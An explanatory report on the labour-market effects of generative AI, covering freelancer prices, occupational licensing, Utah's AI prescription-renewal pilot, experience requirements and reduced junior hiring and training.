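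These results fit that account, but they do not measure how the money was divided. The 3.75-hour difference also seems too large to be the effect of generative AI in 2023, when most firms had barely begun to use it. The survey samples different people each year, so changes in who answered may account for part of it. Over the full two decades, the corresponding difference within occupations for AI in general was only 1.15 hours a week.

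### Freelancers and their prices

Freelancers who charge by the job receive a piece rate with no employer in between. Suppose the novice sells to the client at $12 a case and pays the AI fee. The tool raises the novice's earnings from $24 an hour to $30. If the client then gets the price down to $9.69 a case, the novice earns $24 an hour again.

For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025, and some described this kind of price cut. One recalled an informal rule among freelancers that nobody would design a logo for less than $5. He said people now charged $1 to $3, and he blamed first inexperienced freelancers who undercut the rest, then design templates and AI. Another freelancer heard from a client who offered less, "I can do this with AI, too," an argument that could lower the price even if the client didn't prove it.

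Only three of the 30 participants directly described pressure on prices, so the interviews show how AI can lower a freelancer's rate but not how often it does. No participant thought their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Hasan points out that each freelancer has a reason to adopt AI tools to stay competitive, even if everyone's prices fall once competitors and clients have them too.

### Did the best freelancers lose more?

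In one of the first large studies, which covered the months after ChatGPT's release, Hui and colleagues found that freelancers in exposed occupations got 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* Freelancers with stronger job histories, higher rates and "top-rated" badges lost more, according to WashU Olin's *Study* (2023).

INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025) reports that each 1% of higher past earnings was associated with a further 1.7% fall in monthly income. This estimate cannot be reliable for large differences between freelancers, because it implies that someone with twice the past earnings would lose more than half of their income, when the average loss was 5%. The finding that higher earners lost more is more believable than the size of the estimate.

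Other early studies had more mixed results. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes one in which translators' average earnings fell while web developers' rose, and another in which the lower-quality end of the market was among the hardest hit. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites research by Teutloff and colleagues, who found that in work AI complements, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. AI may therefore lower the value of skill in jobs it can mostly do itself and raise it in others.

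In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, a large freelance platform, through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. The table compares translation, the work most exposed to AI, with work that has no exposure.

| Relative change in contracts | Since ChatGPT's release | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
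| All freelancers | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Strong profiles, relative to weak ones | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Higher-priced freelancers, relative to cheaper ones | −3.2% (not significant) | −7.9% |

A profile counts as strong if its description, qualifications and reputation predicted more contracts before ChatGPT. Many freelancers with strong profiles had been unusually busy and might have become less busy anyway, but that should have happened in unexposed work too. The comparison therefore supports the earlier finding that better-established freelancers lost more. It also suggests that clients now see less reason to pay extra for them, which is consistent with skill compression.

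However, Siddiq and Zhang counted contracts rather than earnings, and a freelancer with fewer contracts might earn as much as before if each one is larger. Their price data are the hourly rates that freelancers posted in March 2026. They report that these rates appear stable over time, but 61% of the contracts were for a fixed price, and posted hourly rates do not show how much those contracts paid. They also could not include anyone who had closed their account by then.

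Contracts for AI-related work tend to be larger. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared Upwork job posts that involve AI with others in the same category and month. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI jobs, but hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. If fixed-price projects also took 41% more time, the larger budgets would amount to only about 8% more per hour.

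These figures cover jobs in which the client asks for AI skills or tools, or wants someone to improve AI output. They exclude freelancers who use AI on ordinary jobs without saying so. The budgets are what clients advertised, which may differ from what they paid. Chin and colleagues work at OpenAI and Upwork, both of which benefit from demand for AI work.

Upwork (2026) reports a much larger difference, with freelancers who do AI work earning 34% more an hour than those who do not. This figure compares people who may do quite different jobs, such as programming and data entry. Most of the gap probably reflects the type of work and who does it, because clients offer almost the same hourly rate for AI-related and other work within a category.

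## Licences, degrees and experience requirements

A freelancer can use AI to take on a new kind of work as soon as a client agrees to pay for it. Many other workers first need a *credential*, meaning a licence, degree or record of experience that the law or an employer requires. AI can give people the ability to do the work without giving them the credential. Humlum and Vestergaard find that some Danish chatbot users move into jobs with no formal credential requirement.

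An employer can drop its demand for a degree or experience whenever it expects to profit from doing so, but only lawmakers or a regulator can change a licensing requirement.

### What a licence is worth

*Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013) reports that 29% of surveyed US workers needed a government licence for their job. These workers earned about 18% more than similar workers without one, probably in part because they were more able or better trained in ways the survey didn't measure.

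*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) compares occupations that some states license and others do not. It estimates that licensing raises pay by about 15% and cuts employment in the occupation by about 29%. The higher pay covers only about 60% of what workers spend, in time and money, on the required training, so on average they don't gain from licensing. But someone who already holds a licence has already done the training, and would lose the extra pay if the state abolished the licence.

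Suppose the call centre's client sells insurance, and the state lets only licensed agents handle its cases. The firm's novices and experts all have licences. The shop workers nearby do not, although with the AI tool they could resolve 2.4 cases an hour for $17. The law prevents them from competing for the work, which could otherwise push a novice's pay down to $18.52 and an expert's to $22.75.

If an employer leaves a licensed novice's pay at $20, it keeps the $6 gain from the tool, just as it would if the job required no licence. A self-employed licence holder, such as a dentist who owns a practice, does better because there is no employer to share the gain with.

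Licence holders can also lose from their own higher productivity. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's wage equation, a tool that makes everyone in an occupation 20% more productive raises pay by about 10% if nobody new can enter and the price elasticity of demand is 2. If the number of workers also grew by 30%, pay would fall by about 4%, so in this case the limit on entry is worth a lot to licence holders. But if the elasticity is 0.5, pay falls by about 17% even with no newcomers. Customers want little extra work, so the price drops far enough to give them more than the whole gain despite the licence.

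### When a licence holder has to sign

Regulators often let a less qualified person do the work if a licence holder approves it. This rule can make licence holders more valuable than a complete ban on unlicensed work would.

Suppose the state lets shop workers handle the insurance cases as long as a licensed expert checks each one, and each check takes four minutes. A newcomer's case brings in $12 and costs $7.58 in pay and AI fees, leaving $4.42. An expert can check 15 cases an hour, so an hour of checking is worth about $66 to the firm, compared with $36 for an hour the expert spends resolving cases alone.

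| Rule | Who may resolve cases | Value of an expert's hour | Competition from newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licence | Licence holders | $36 | None |
| Approval by a licence holder | Anyone, with a check on each case | $66 | For resolving cases, but not for checking them |
| No licence | Anyone | $36 | Could push an expert's pay to $22.75 |

The $66 depends on experts being scarce. One expert can check the work of about six newcomers, so a firm with 20 experts would need 125 newcomers, and enough cases for all of them, to keep its experts busy checking. If a check took more than about seven minutes, the firm would do better to have its experts resolve cases themselves.

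### Nurses who do doctors' work

*Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024) argues that AI could let many more people do expert work. Computers made information easy to get, but decisions still fell to people with long training, such as doctors and lawyers, whose judgement became more valuable. AI can support judgement itself, so workers with some of the relevant training could use it to make decisions that now belong to a small elite. That could raise their pay and lower the price of health care, legal help and education.

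Autor's main example is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree. Nurse practitioners can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only physicians could once do. Their number in the US nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median pay in 2022 was $125,900. An occupation can therefore grow quickly and still pay well, at least where demand is strong and entrants need years of training.

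The nurse practitioner example has little to do with AI, as Autor acknowledges, and he gives most of the credit to institutions. From the 1960s on, nurses and doctors set up training programmes and a certificate, and they won changes to state law despite opposition from the American Medical Association, the doctors' main lobby. Electronic records helped nurse practitioners make better decisions, but they came later and could not have given anyone the right to prescribe.

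Autor also doubts that AI will enable people with no training to do high-stakes work. An experienced medical worker could probably learn to use a new type of catheter with an AI's guidance. An untrained person might manage it too, but only if nothing went wrong. On this view, AI moves people up from one level of expertise to the next, so relaxing medical licensing rules would mainly benefit nurses, pharmacists and technicians, and would do little for untrained people such as shop workers.

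### What wider rules did to pay and prices

*Scope-of-practice laws* determine which tasks each licensed occupation may do. US states have relaxed them for nurse practitioners at different times, so economists can compare pay and prices under different rules. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) found that where only physicians could prescribe controlled drugs, nurse practitioners earned less and worked fewer hours, while physicians earned more and worked longer. The stricter rules also raised the price of a routine check-up for a healthy child by 3% to 16%.

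Relaxing the rules seems to move money from physicians to nurse practitioners and to whoever pays for the visit. In the United States, the payer is often an insurer, in which case patients gain only if it lowers their premiums or charges. States that relaxed their rules may have differed in other ways, such as having fewer doctors, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

Kleiner, Marier and colleagues found no sign that the wider rules harmed patients, judging by infant deaths and the cost of malpractice insurance, but both are crude measures of the quality of a check-up. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) provides better evidence from emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Who happened to be on duty partly determined whether a patient saw a nurse practitioner or a doctor. Patients seen by nurse practitioners stayed 11% longer and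 had 20% more preventable hospital admissions over the next 30 days. The extra care cost more than the hospitals saved on pay.

This is a good argument for keeping some work with doctors, though the evidence comes from emergency medicine, which is harder than a child's check-up. But the licence was a poor guide to an individual clinician's skill. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be better than a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time. An AI tool that mostly helped the weaker clinicians could narrow the difference between the professions and so weaken the safety case for separate rules. Chan and Chen's data don't show whether it would.

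### An AI that renews prescriptions

Utah has gone further than most states by letting an AI do part of a physician's job. In January 2026, it began a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract on safety and privacy. The state did not give the AI a licence. Federal law also restricts prescribing to licensed professionals, but the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

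The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the AI from writing new prescriptions, changing a treatment or handling controlled substances. In the pilot's first phase, a licensed clinician must authorise every request.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It passed the other 28% to a physician, TechTarget reports. If the state dropped the review of recommended renewals, and each request took a doctor equally long, a doctor could cover about 3.6 times as many requests as before. The true figure would be lower, because the AI presumably passes on the harder cases.

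Dropping the review would also let through the renewals that physicians now reject or question, about 6 or 7 in every 100 requests. After roughly three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. The state had no robust evidence of benefits by then, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. The safety assurances are also weak because the sample is small and the reviewers work for the company, though the state has begun its own review.

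Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in March to halt its programme for renewing prescriptions with AI, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). They warned that drugs renewed automatically can have side effects or interact with other medicines. Doctors gain financially when only they may prescribe, but the warning may still be right. A patient usually can't judge whether a renewal is safe, and a mistake may be impossible to undo.

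A licence also identifies someone a patient can sue and a board can discipline. Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm its products cause, and patients who skip the visit may miss preventive care, as Mello points out in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state could address these problems without a ban, for instance by requiring the company to accept liability or by requiring a yearly visit.

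In October 2026, Utah expanded the programme with three more pilots, for first acne prescriptions, further prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The pilots could eventually lead to care plans and medication without human review, according to Vaidya (*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). Nolla Health's acne service starts at $4.99 a month and goes through three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

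At that price, much of the gain would go to patients, and the rest to the AI companies and the few doctors they employ. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told the Associated Press that he envisions doctors managing thousands more patients than they can today. Like the experts who check newcomers' cases, those doctors could become very valuable while the law requires their approval. Nurses and pharmacists gain no new work from this kind of pilot, because the state relaxed the rule for a machine and not, as Autor hoped, for people with some training.

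Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, ABC News reports. Such a licence could itself become an entry barrier. If only a few companies can afford the required tests, they could charge more than $4.99.

Legal regulators have made similar changes, some for people and some for software. Arizona licenses legal paraprofessionals, who are not lawyers but may advise and represent clients in limited areas such as family law. In 2025, England's Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI, a law firm whose software helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. At launch it charged £2 for a reminder letter, a price few solicitors could match if they wrote the letters themselves. Named solicitors remain responsible for the work but do not have to write each letter.

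### London's taxi drivers

A strict licence protects its holders only while customers have no legal alternative. To drive a black cab anywhere in London, drivers must pass the Knowledge, a series of exams on thousands of streets and hundreds of routes. Learning them usually takes three or four years. In return, only black cabs may pick up passengers who hail them in the street.

Satellite navigation gave other drivers the routes that cab drivers had learned. Autor concludes that it made the cab drivers' hard-earned expertise "technologically obsolete and economically superfluous". The law still requires new cab drivers to pass the exams.

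But London also has minicabs, which passengers must book in advance and whose drivers need a different licence that doesn't require the Knowledge. Booking a minicab used to mean a phone call and a wait. From 2012, Uber made it nearly as quick as hailing a cab, and a minicab driver with a phone no longer needed to know the streets.

| Licensed drivers in London (approximate) | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
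| Black cabs | 25,000 | 17,000 |
| Minicabs and similar vehicles | 65,000 | Over 100,000 |

The number of black-cab drivers held steady for years after satellite navigation became common. This suggests that navigation alone did them little harm, and most of the damage came when Uber combined it with fast booking. Uber did not cause the whole fall in driver numbers, because the pandemic and the price of the electric cabs that London now requires also drove some people out of the trade.

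Good figures on black-cab earnings are scarce because most drivers are self-employed. The best evidence on what established drivers lose comes from the United States. *Drivers of Disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2018) compared cities before and after Uber arrived and found that the hourly earnings of employed taxi drivers fell by about 10% relative to cities without it. The number of traditional taxi jobs did not fall. Transport for London sets the taxi fare, so black-cab drivers would lose mainly by waiting longer between passengers.

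The newcomers gained, but they earned less than cab drivers used to. In *Uber Happy?* (2019), Berger, Frey and colleagues found that the median Uber driver in London earned about £11 an hour after costs. About half said their income had risen since they joined Uber, and most had left another job to do so. Passengers got cheaper and quicker rides, and Uber took a commission on each one. Drivers, passengers and Uber therefore shared the gain, even though the government never relaxed the cab drivers' licence.

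### Degrees as signals

Employers often ask for a degree even when no law requires one. The degree may have taught skills the job needs. It may also be a *signal*, revealing ability because able people find it easier to get. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that such a signal can raise pay even if the student learned nothing useful, provided less able people find that getting it takes more effort than it is worth.

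AI can reduce the value of a degree. In an experiment in Argentina, an AI assistant closed about three quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated people on a business task. An employer with such an assistant has less reason to pay for what a degree teaches.

The call centre also has less to gain from identifying able applicants. Before the tool, an hour of an expert's work was worth $12 more to the call centre than an hour of a novice's. With the tool, the difference is $6. If a degree perfectly identified which applicants would perform like experts, the most the call centre could profitably pay for that information would fall by half.

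However, employers may come to rely more on degrees if AI also makes other signals easier to fake. Job applications are the clearest case so far. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between 2021 and mid-2024 on Freelancer.com, a large freelance platform where applicants name a price and write a short proposal. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job. In a check on a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's about as closely as another human's did.

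| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Value to employers of a proposal one standard deviation better tailored | $25.67 | $14.85 |

The last row shows how much more an applicant could charge without lowering their chance of getting the job. Before ChatGPT, a tailored proposal showed that the applicant had spent time on it, and people who spent more time were more likely to finish the job with a top rating. By 2024, a better-tailored proposal no longer predicted success. Among proposals from the platform's AI writing tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time.

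Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if proposals contained no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. More able freelancers tend to ask for higher prices, and without a credible proposal they cannot show that they are worth it.

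Employers hardly gained from the lower wages because they also hired worse workers. Their surplus rose by less than 1%, while workers' surplus fell by 4%. This differs from skill compression because the weaker workers are as weak as before but harder for employers to spot.

These results come from a simulation that probably overstates the effect so far, since employers in 2024 still paid something for a tailored proposal. The average winning bid on the platform fell from about $113 to $108, but the doubling of applicants per job could also explain that.

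*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines what employers did after the same platform introduced its writing tool in April 2023. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer became 52% weaker, while the link between a worker's reputation score, which is based on past jobs, and a reply became 22% stronger. The study found no change in wages or total hiring, though its data end five months after the launch.

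Able newcomers have the most to lose from this shift, because they can no longer prove themselves with a careful application letter and have no record to show instead. Past work is a much better signal than a letter, since AI cannot produce five years of satisfied clients, but people can build a record only if someone hires them first.

### More experience for the same job title

Employers of software developers have also begun to ask for more experience. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, used data on nearly all US online job adverts. The experience required in adverts for software developers averaged 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and 5.64 a year later.

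An average like this can rise because firms advertise more senior jobs or because they ask for more experience in the same jobs. To separate the two, Westby and colleagues recalculated the average twice. It rose by 0.35 years when they changed only what each job title required, keeping the mix of titles at its earlier level, and by 0.01 years when they changed only the mix. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from employers asking for more experience under the same title.

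Adverts for junior developers, defined as those requiring three years' experience or less, fell by about 14% relative to adverts for senior ones. This partly reflects the rise in experience requirements, because an advert that used to require three years and now requires four moves from the junior group to the senior one. Some of the missing junior jobs may still exist but require more experience.

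AI skills did not help beginners get past experience requirements. Between October 2022 and October 2024, monthly junior job adverts asking for AI or machine learning skills fell from 1,915 to 1,029, while senior ones fell from 4,338 to 3,934. The remaining junior adverts put more emphasis on communication, problem solving and attention to detail.

Employers asked for more experience even as experiments showed AI helping the less experienced most. Westby and colleagues think this is because AI does much of the routine coding that juniors used to do, leaving work that requires people who can judge and combine the AI's output.

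A weak job market is the main rival explanation. Employers tend to raise their requirements when they have many applicants and lower them when they have fewer. Fortune (2026) reports that the demand for more experience is especially strong in tech, where hiring is weakest and employers have more bargaining power than applicants. Some companies may also be spending less on staff to pay for AI equipment. In that case, AI would be the cause even though it wasn't doing anyone's work.

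Westby and colleagues checked whether adverts for junior jobs had also fallen in similar occupations. The fall was 11% to 13% larger for software developers than for other computer and mathematical workers, and they found no clear fall for mechanical engineers. A general slump in technical hiring therefore can't explain the whole result. But software companies had hired unusually heavily during the pandemic, so their hiring may have slumped more than other companies' did. The change also began almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, before many firms could have reorganised their work around it.

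If weak demand led employers to raise their requirements, they should relax them as hiring recovers. US adverts for software developers rose between May 2025 and May 2026, and senior roles made up 71% of the increase, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. This fits the AI explanation better, although senior roles were probably already a large share of adverts.

Whatever the cause, an experience requirement gives some of the gain from AI to people who already have the experience, because it protects them from cheaper competitors. This protection is weaker than that of a licence. Suppose every call centre hired only experts, at $10 in pay per case. A firm that instead hired novices at $20 an hour and gave them the AI tool would pay $8.15 per case and could undercut the rest. The requirement would last only if experts were better in some way that the number of cases does not measure, or if AI could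 do the novices' cases for less.

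## Junior hiring and training

In the call centre, resolving a case costs the firm $8.15 with a novice using the AI tool and $10 with an expert, so the firm has a reason to replace experts with novices. Yet since 2022, US employers have hired fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, so novices, whom AI helps most, may also be the least likely to get hired.

### More novices or fewer

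Unlike the researchers in the experiments, an employer can change who does which tasks. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025; revised May 2026) separates three effects of AI on the number of juniors a firm needs. AI may take over some of the juniors' tasks entirely. It makes juniors faster at the tasks they keep, so the same work needs fewer of them. It may also let juniors do work that used to require someone senior, and only this effect reliably increases demand for them.

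Suppose the call centre has 100 novices who together resolve 200 routine cases an hour and 20 experts who together resolve 60 hard ones, and the client has no more cases to send.

| | Novices needed | Experts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 20 |
| AI resolves 44 routine cases alone | 78 | 20 |
| The tool also speeds novices up to 2.6 cases an hour | 60 | 20 |
| Novices also take over 39 of the hard cases | 75 | 7 |

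Even if AI resolved no cases on its own, the firm could keep all 100 novices only by giving them all of the experts' cases. It would have more need for them if the client sent extra work. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, juniors take on more tasks if AI helps them much more than it helps seniors and senior work is only slightly harder than junior work.

The firm could also give the novices' cases to experts who use AI. Suppose AI drafts a solution to a routine case for $1, and an expert takes four minutes to check it, which costs $2 in pay. If the draft is wrong, the expert resolves the case from scratch for another $10. This is cheaper than using novices unless the AI gets more than about half of the cases wrong. If each check takes 12 minutes, that threshold drops to an error rate of about 12%. So experts replace novices where AI can do most of a task alone and an expert can check the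 result quickly.

The economist Garicano similarly distinguishes AI as a "co-pilot", which advises a beginner, from AI as a "co-worker", which does the beginner's routine tasks. He thinks the co-pilot role explains why novices gained most in the call-centre study, and the co-worker role explains the fall in young people's employment.

### Young workers on US payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence of that fall. It uses records from ADP, a large payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the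 others. This gap was 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%.

The employment gap between young people in more and less exposed occupations opened because firms hired fewer young people into the exposed ones, not because more of them lost or left their jobs. Departures have slowed since 2022, at least as much in the exposed occupations as in the others. The drop in hiring also fits the rise in experience requirements in software adverts.

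Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked at whether people using Anthropic's Claude for each occupation's tasks mostly hand the task over or work on it together with the AI. For each standard deviation increase in handing over, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds and about 4 points lower among those aged 26 to 30. Working together with AI was not associated with lower employment growth among young workers, and was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. These results are what we would expect from Garicano's distinction, although employers may use AI differently from Claude's users.

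Base pay changed much less than employment. The records leave out bonuses and overtime, so some changes in pay may not show up.

### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen do not present their results as proof that AI caused the decline. Young people's employment growth differs by about 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, but by only about 9 points when they adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, this adjustment removes part of AI's effect. But if something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, the smaller figure is more accurate.

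Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic. Young people's employment in them rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom. The remaining 17 came after November 2022, so the end of the boom cannot easily explain them.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in ADP's payroll data but about 2 in a large government survey, and the survey's figure could be due to chance. The two sources' results are close for professional, information and financial services and differ most for education, health and public administration. ADP's customers tend to be large, and the main sample includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, so some young people may have found work at firms outside it.

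Some critics, including Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo (Fortune, 2026), blame a general lack of hiring. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates hardly changes the 18-point difference, and adjusting for remote work reduces it to about 15. But the interest-rate measure is imperfect because it uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods.

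### Similar falls after earlier recessions

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked whether something similar had happened before AI could have been the cause. They used US administrative data to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44, in the 20% of industries most exposed to generative AI and in the rest. They then repeated the comparison for the periods around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. The percentages below are calculated from the changes in log employment they report.

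| Change in employment | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Extra fall for the young in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The last row is nearly the same in all three periods, so something other than AI could explain a fall of this kind. Young people depend on new openings, so a shortage of openings in office work would hurt them most, whatever the cause.

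Still, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs in both earlier recessions, whereas their employment has recently held steady or grown slightly. The recent period has also had no comparable recession. In recession-free three-year windows between 2004 and 2019, the figure in the last row was nearly always between −8% and +9%. The recent fall is therefore unusual for a time without a recession, but it is no longer clearly distinguishable from chance when Meng and Chen compare industries only within the same broad sector.

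They also examined a monthly household survey, which shows almost no gap until June 2025 and a gap of about 12% from July 2025 to September 2026. A gap that opened so late would be hard to blame on the interest rate rises of 2022. But the survey is so small that it could have missed an earlier gap of up to about 10%, and the later gap nearly disappears when every combination of occupation, state and month is weighted equally.

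### Firms that brought in AI

A more direct test is whether junior employment falls at firms that use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger used LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised a job that involved integrating generative AI into its work or running it there. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, accounting for under 4% of the firms but about 16% of the jobs.

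Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment at adopters kept growing as before. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm gives a similar figure, so a shock that hit all of a firm's staff equally cannot explain the result. Junior employment fell mainly because adopters slowed their hiring. Fewer juniors left these firms, and slightly more were promoted.

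Job adverts help explain this. After 2023, firms that had adopted AI increasingly left tasks that AI can do out of their junior adverts, and they did not noticeably add senior tasks. In the call-centre table, the firm would then have fewer novices and the same 20 experts.

Hosseini and Lichtinger lined firms up by the date of their first such advert. They found no significant difference in junior employment over the two years before it, but junior employment fell by about 8% over the two years after. This timing makes it less likely that adopters hired fewer juniors for other reasons.

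The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, which is harder to explain. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If those firms overestimated AI, the decline may be temporary. Some juniors whom adopters did not hire may have found jobs at other firms, so the 9% does not measure jobs lost across the economy.

### Sweden and its neighbours

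*Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses payroll reports on everyone employed in Sweden to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same employer. By early 2025, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen relative to less exposed ones, by 5.5% among 22- to 25-year-olds and 4.9% among those aged 26 to 30. Among workers over 50, it had risen 1.3%.

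Job adverts in Sweden began to fall in April 2022, when the central bank first raised interest rates, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Adverts for occupations highly exposed to AI then fell by about 12% more than those for other occupations. The further fall after ChatGPT's release was about 6% and could be due to chance. Higher interest rates may therefore explain why firms advertised fewer jobs overall, while something later changed whom they hired.

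In a ProMarket article, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues report that the change in employment among the youngest workers came mostly from reduced hiring, with an effect on departures only about a quarter as large. Swedish law generally protects the longest-serving staff in layoffs, which could also shift employment towards older workers, but mainly through departures. The bigger weaknesses are that the study does not observe which employers use AI, and that exposed and unexposed occupations were already on different paths before 2022, although for the young the earlier trend ran in the opposite direction.

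Finnish researchers used a very similar method and found no comparable effect. Adjusting the Swedish data to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations hardly changes the result, so the difference must come from something else, such as vocational training or how intensively firms use AI. Danish employers that adopted AI did not cut junior hiring either.

### Where AI brought in young workers

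Other studies have found more junior hiring. Meng and Chen cite work by Baird and colleagues, who found that firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers.

*AI in the Office and the Factory* (De Souza 2025, revised June 2026) finds both outcomes within Brazil. De Souza measured how closely each occupation's tasks match the descriptions of AI programs in an official software registry. Because firms might build AI for occupations that are already shrinking, he relied on changes in the supply of American programming resources, which make some kinds of AI cheaper to develop in Brazil.

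Each additional standard deviation of exposure raised employment by about 2%, mainly among people aged 20 to 39 and those who had not finished high school. In factories, farms and other production work, employment rose by roughly 3% to 5%. In office work, it fell by about as much, especially among young people who processed data. De Souza argues that this is because AI replaces people who collect and organise information but helps people who act on it. For example, software that predicts when a machine will fail lets a less experienced operator make decisions that used to require an expert.

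Pay rose slightly for workers of the same ability and background, but average pay in exposed occupations did not change because the newcomers were people who tend to earn less.

The factory result is weak evidence about chatbots, since 99% of the registered AI makes predictions. De Souza's estimates for generative AI suggest lower employment and an older workforce. He compares occupations rather than firms that did and did not adopt AI. Customer support falls between his two groups, because an agent has to find information and decide what to do with it.

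### How beginners pay for training

If firms hire fewer beginners, they may also train fewer experts. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms are reluctant to pay for training in general skills, because a rival can hire the worker afterwards. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* describes the usual solution, in which beginners do useful work while they learn and accept less than it is worth. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which covers the salary and helps pay for the training.

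Suppose a call-centre novice takes two years, at 2,000 hours a year, to become an expert, and each hour of the novice's work takes $3 worth of experts' time. Before AI, the firm makes $4 on each of those hours, not counting the experts' time, so it comes out $1 an hour ahead even if the novice leaves as soon as the training ends. Part of the apparent markdown is therefore the novice's payment for training.

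As in the earlier example, suppose AI can resolve routine cases alone for $7 each, so a novice with the tool is worth only $17 an hour. If the firm pays the novice $20, it loses $3 an hour on wages and another $3 on experts' time, or $24,000 over the two years. It can recover this if the new expert stays for two more years at $30 an hour while doing work worth $36. But a rival with no training costs to recover can offer $33. If the firm has to match that offer, it needs four years to recover the $24,000.

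The novice could restore the bargain by working for $14 an hour, but a shop pays $17, and few beginners can borrow against the wage they hope to earn as experts.

### Garicano and Rayo's model

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model a junior who has no savings and cannot credibly promise to pay later, and who therefore works in exchange for training. AI has opposing effects on the value of this arrangement. Juniors can no longer get training in return for work that AI can do alone. But AI may also make fully trained people more productive, which would give juniors more to learn and make them more valuable late in their training.

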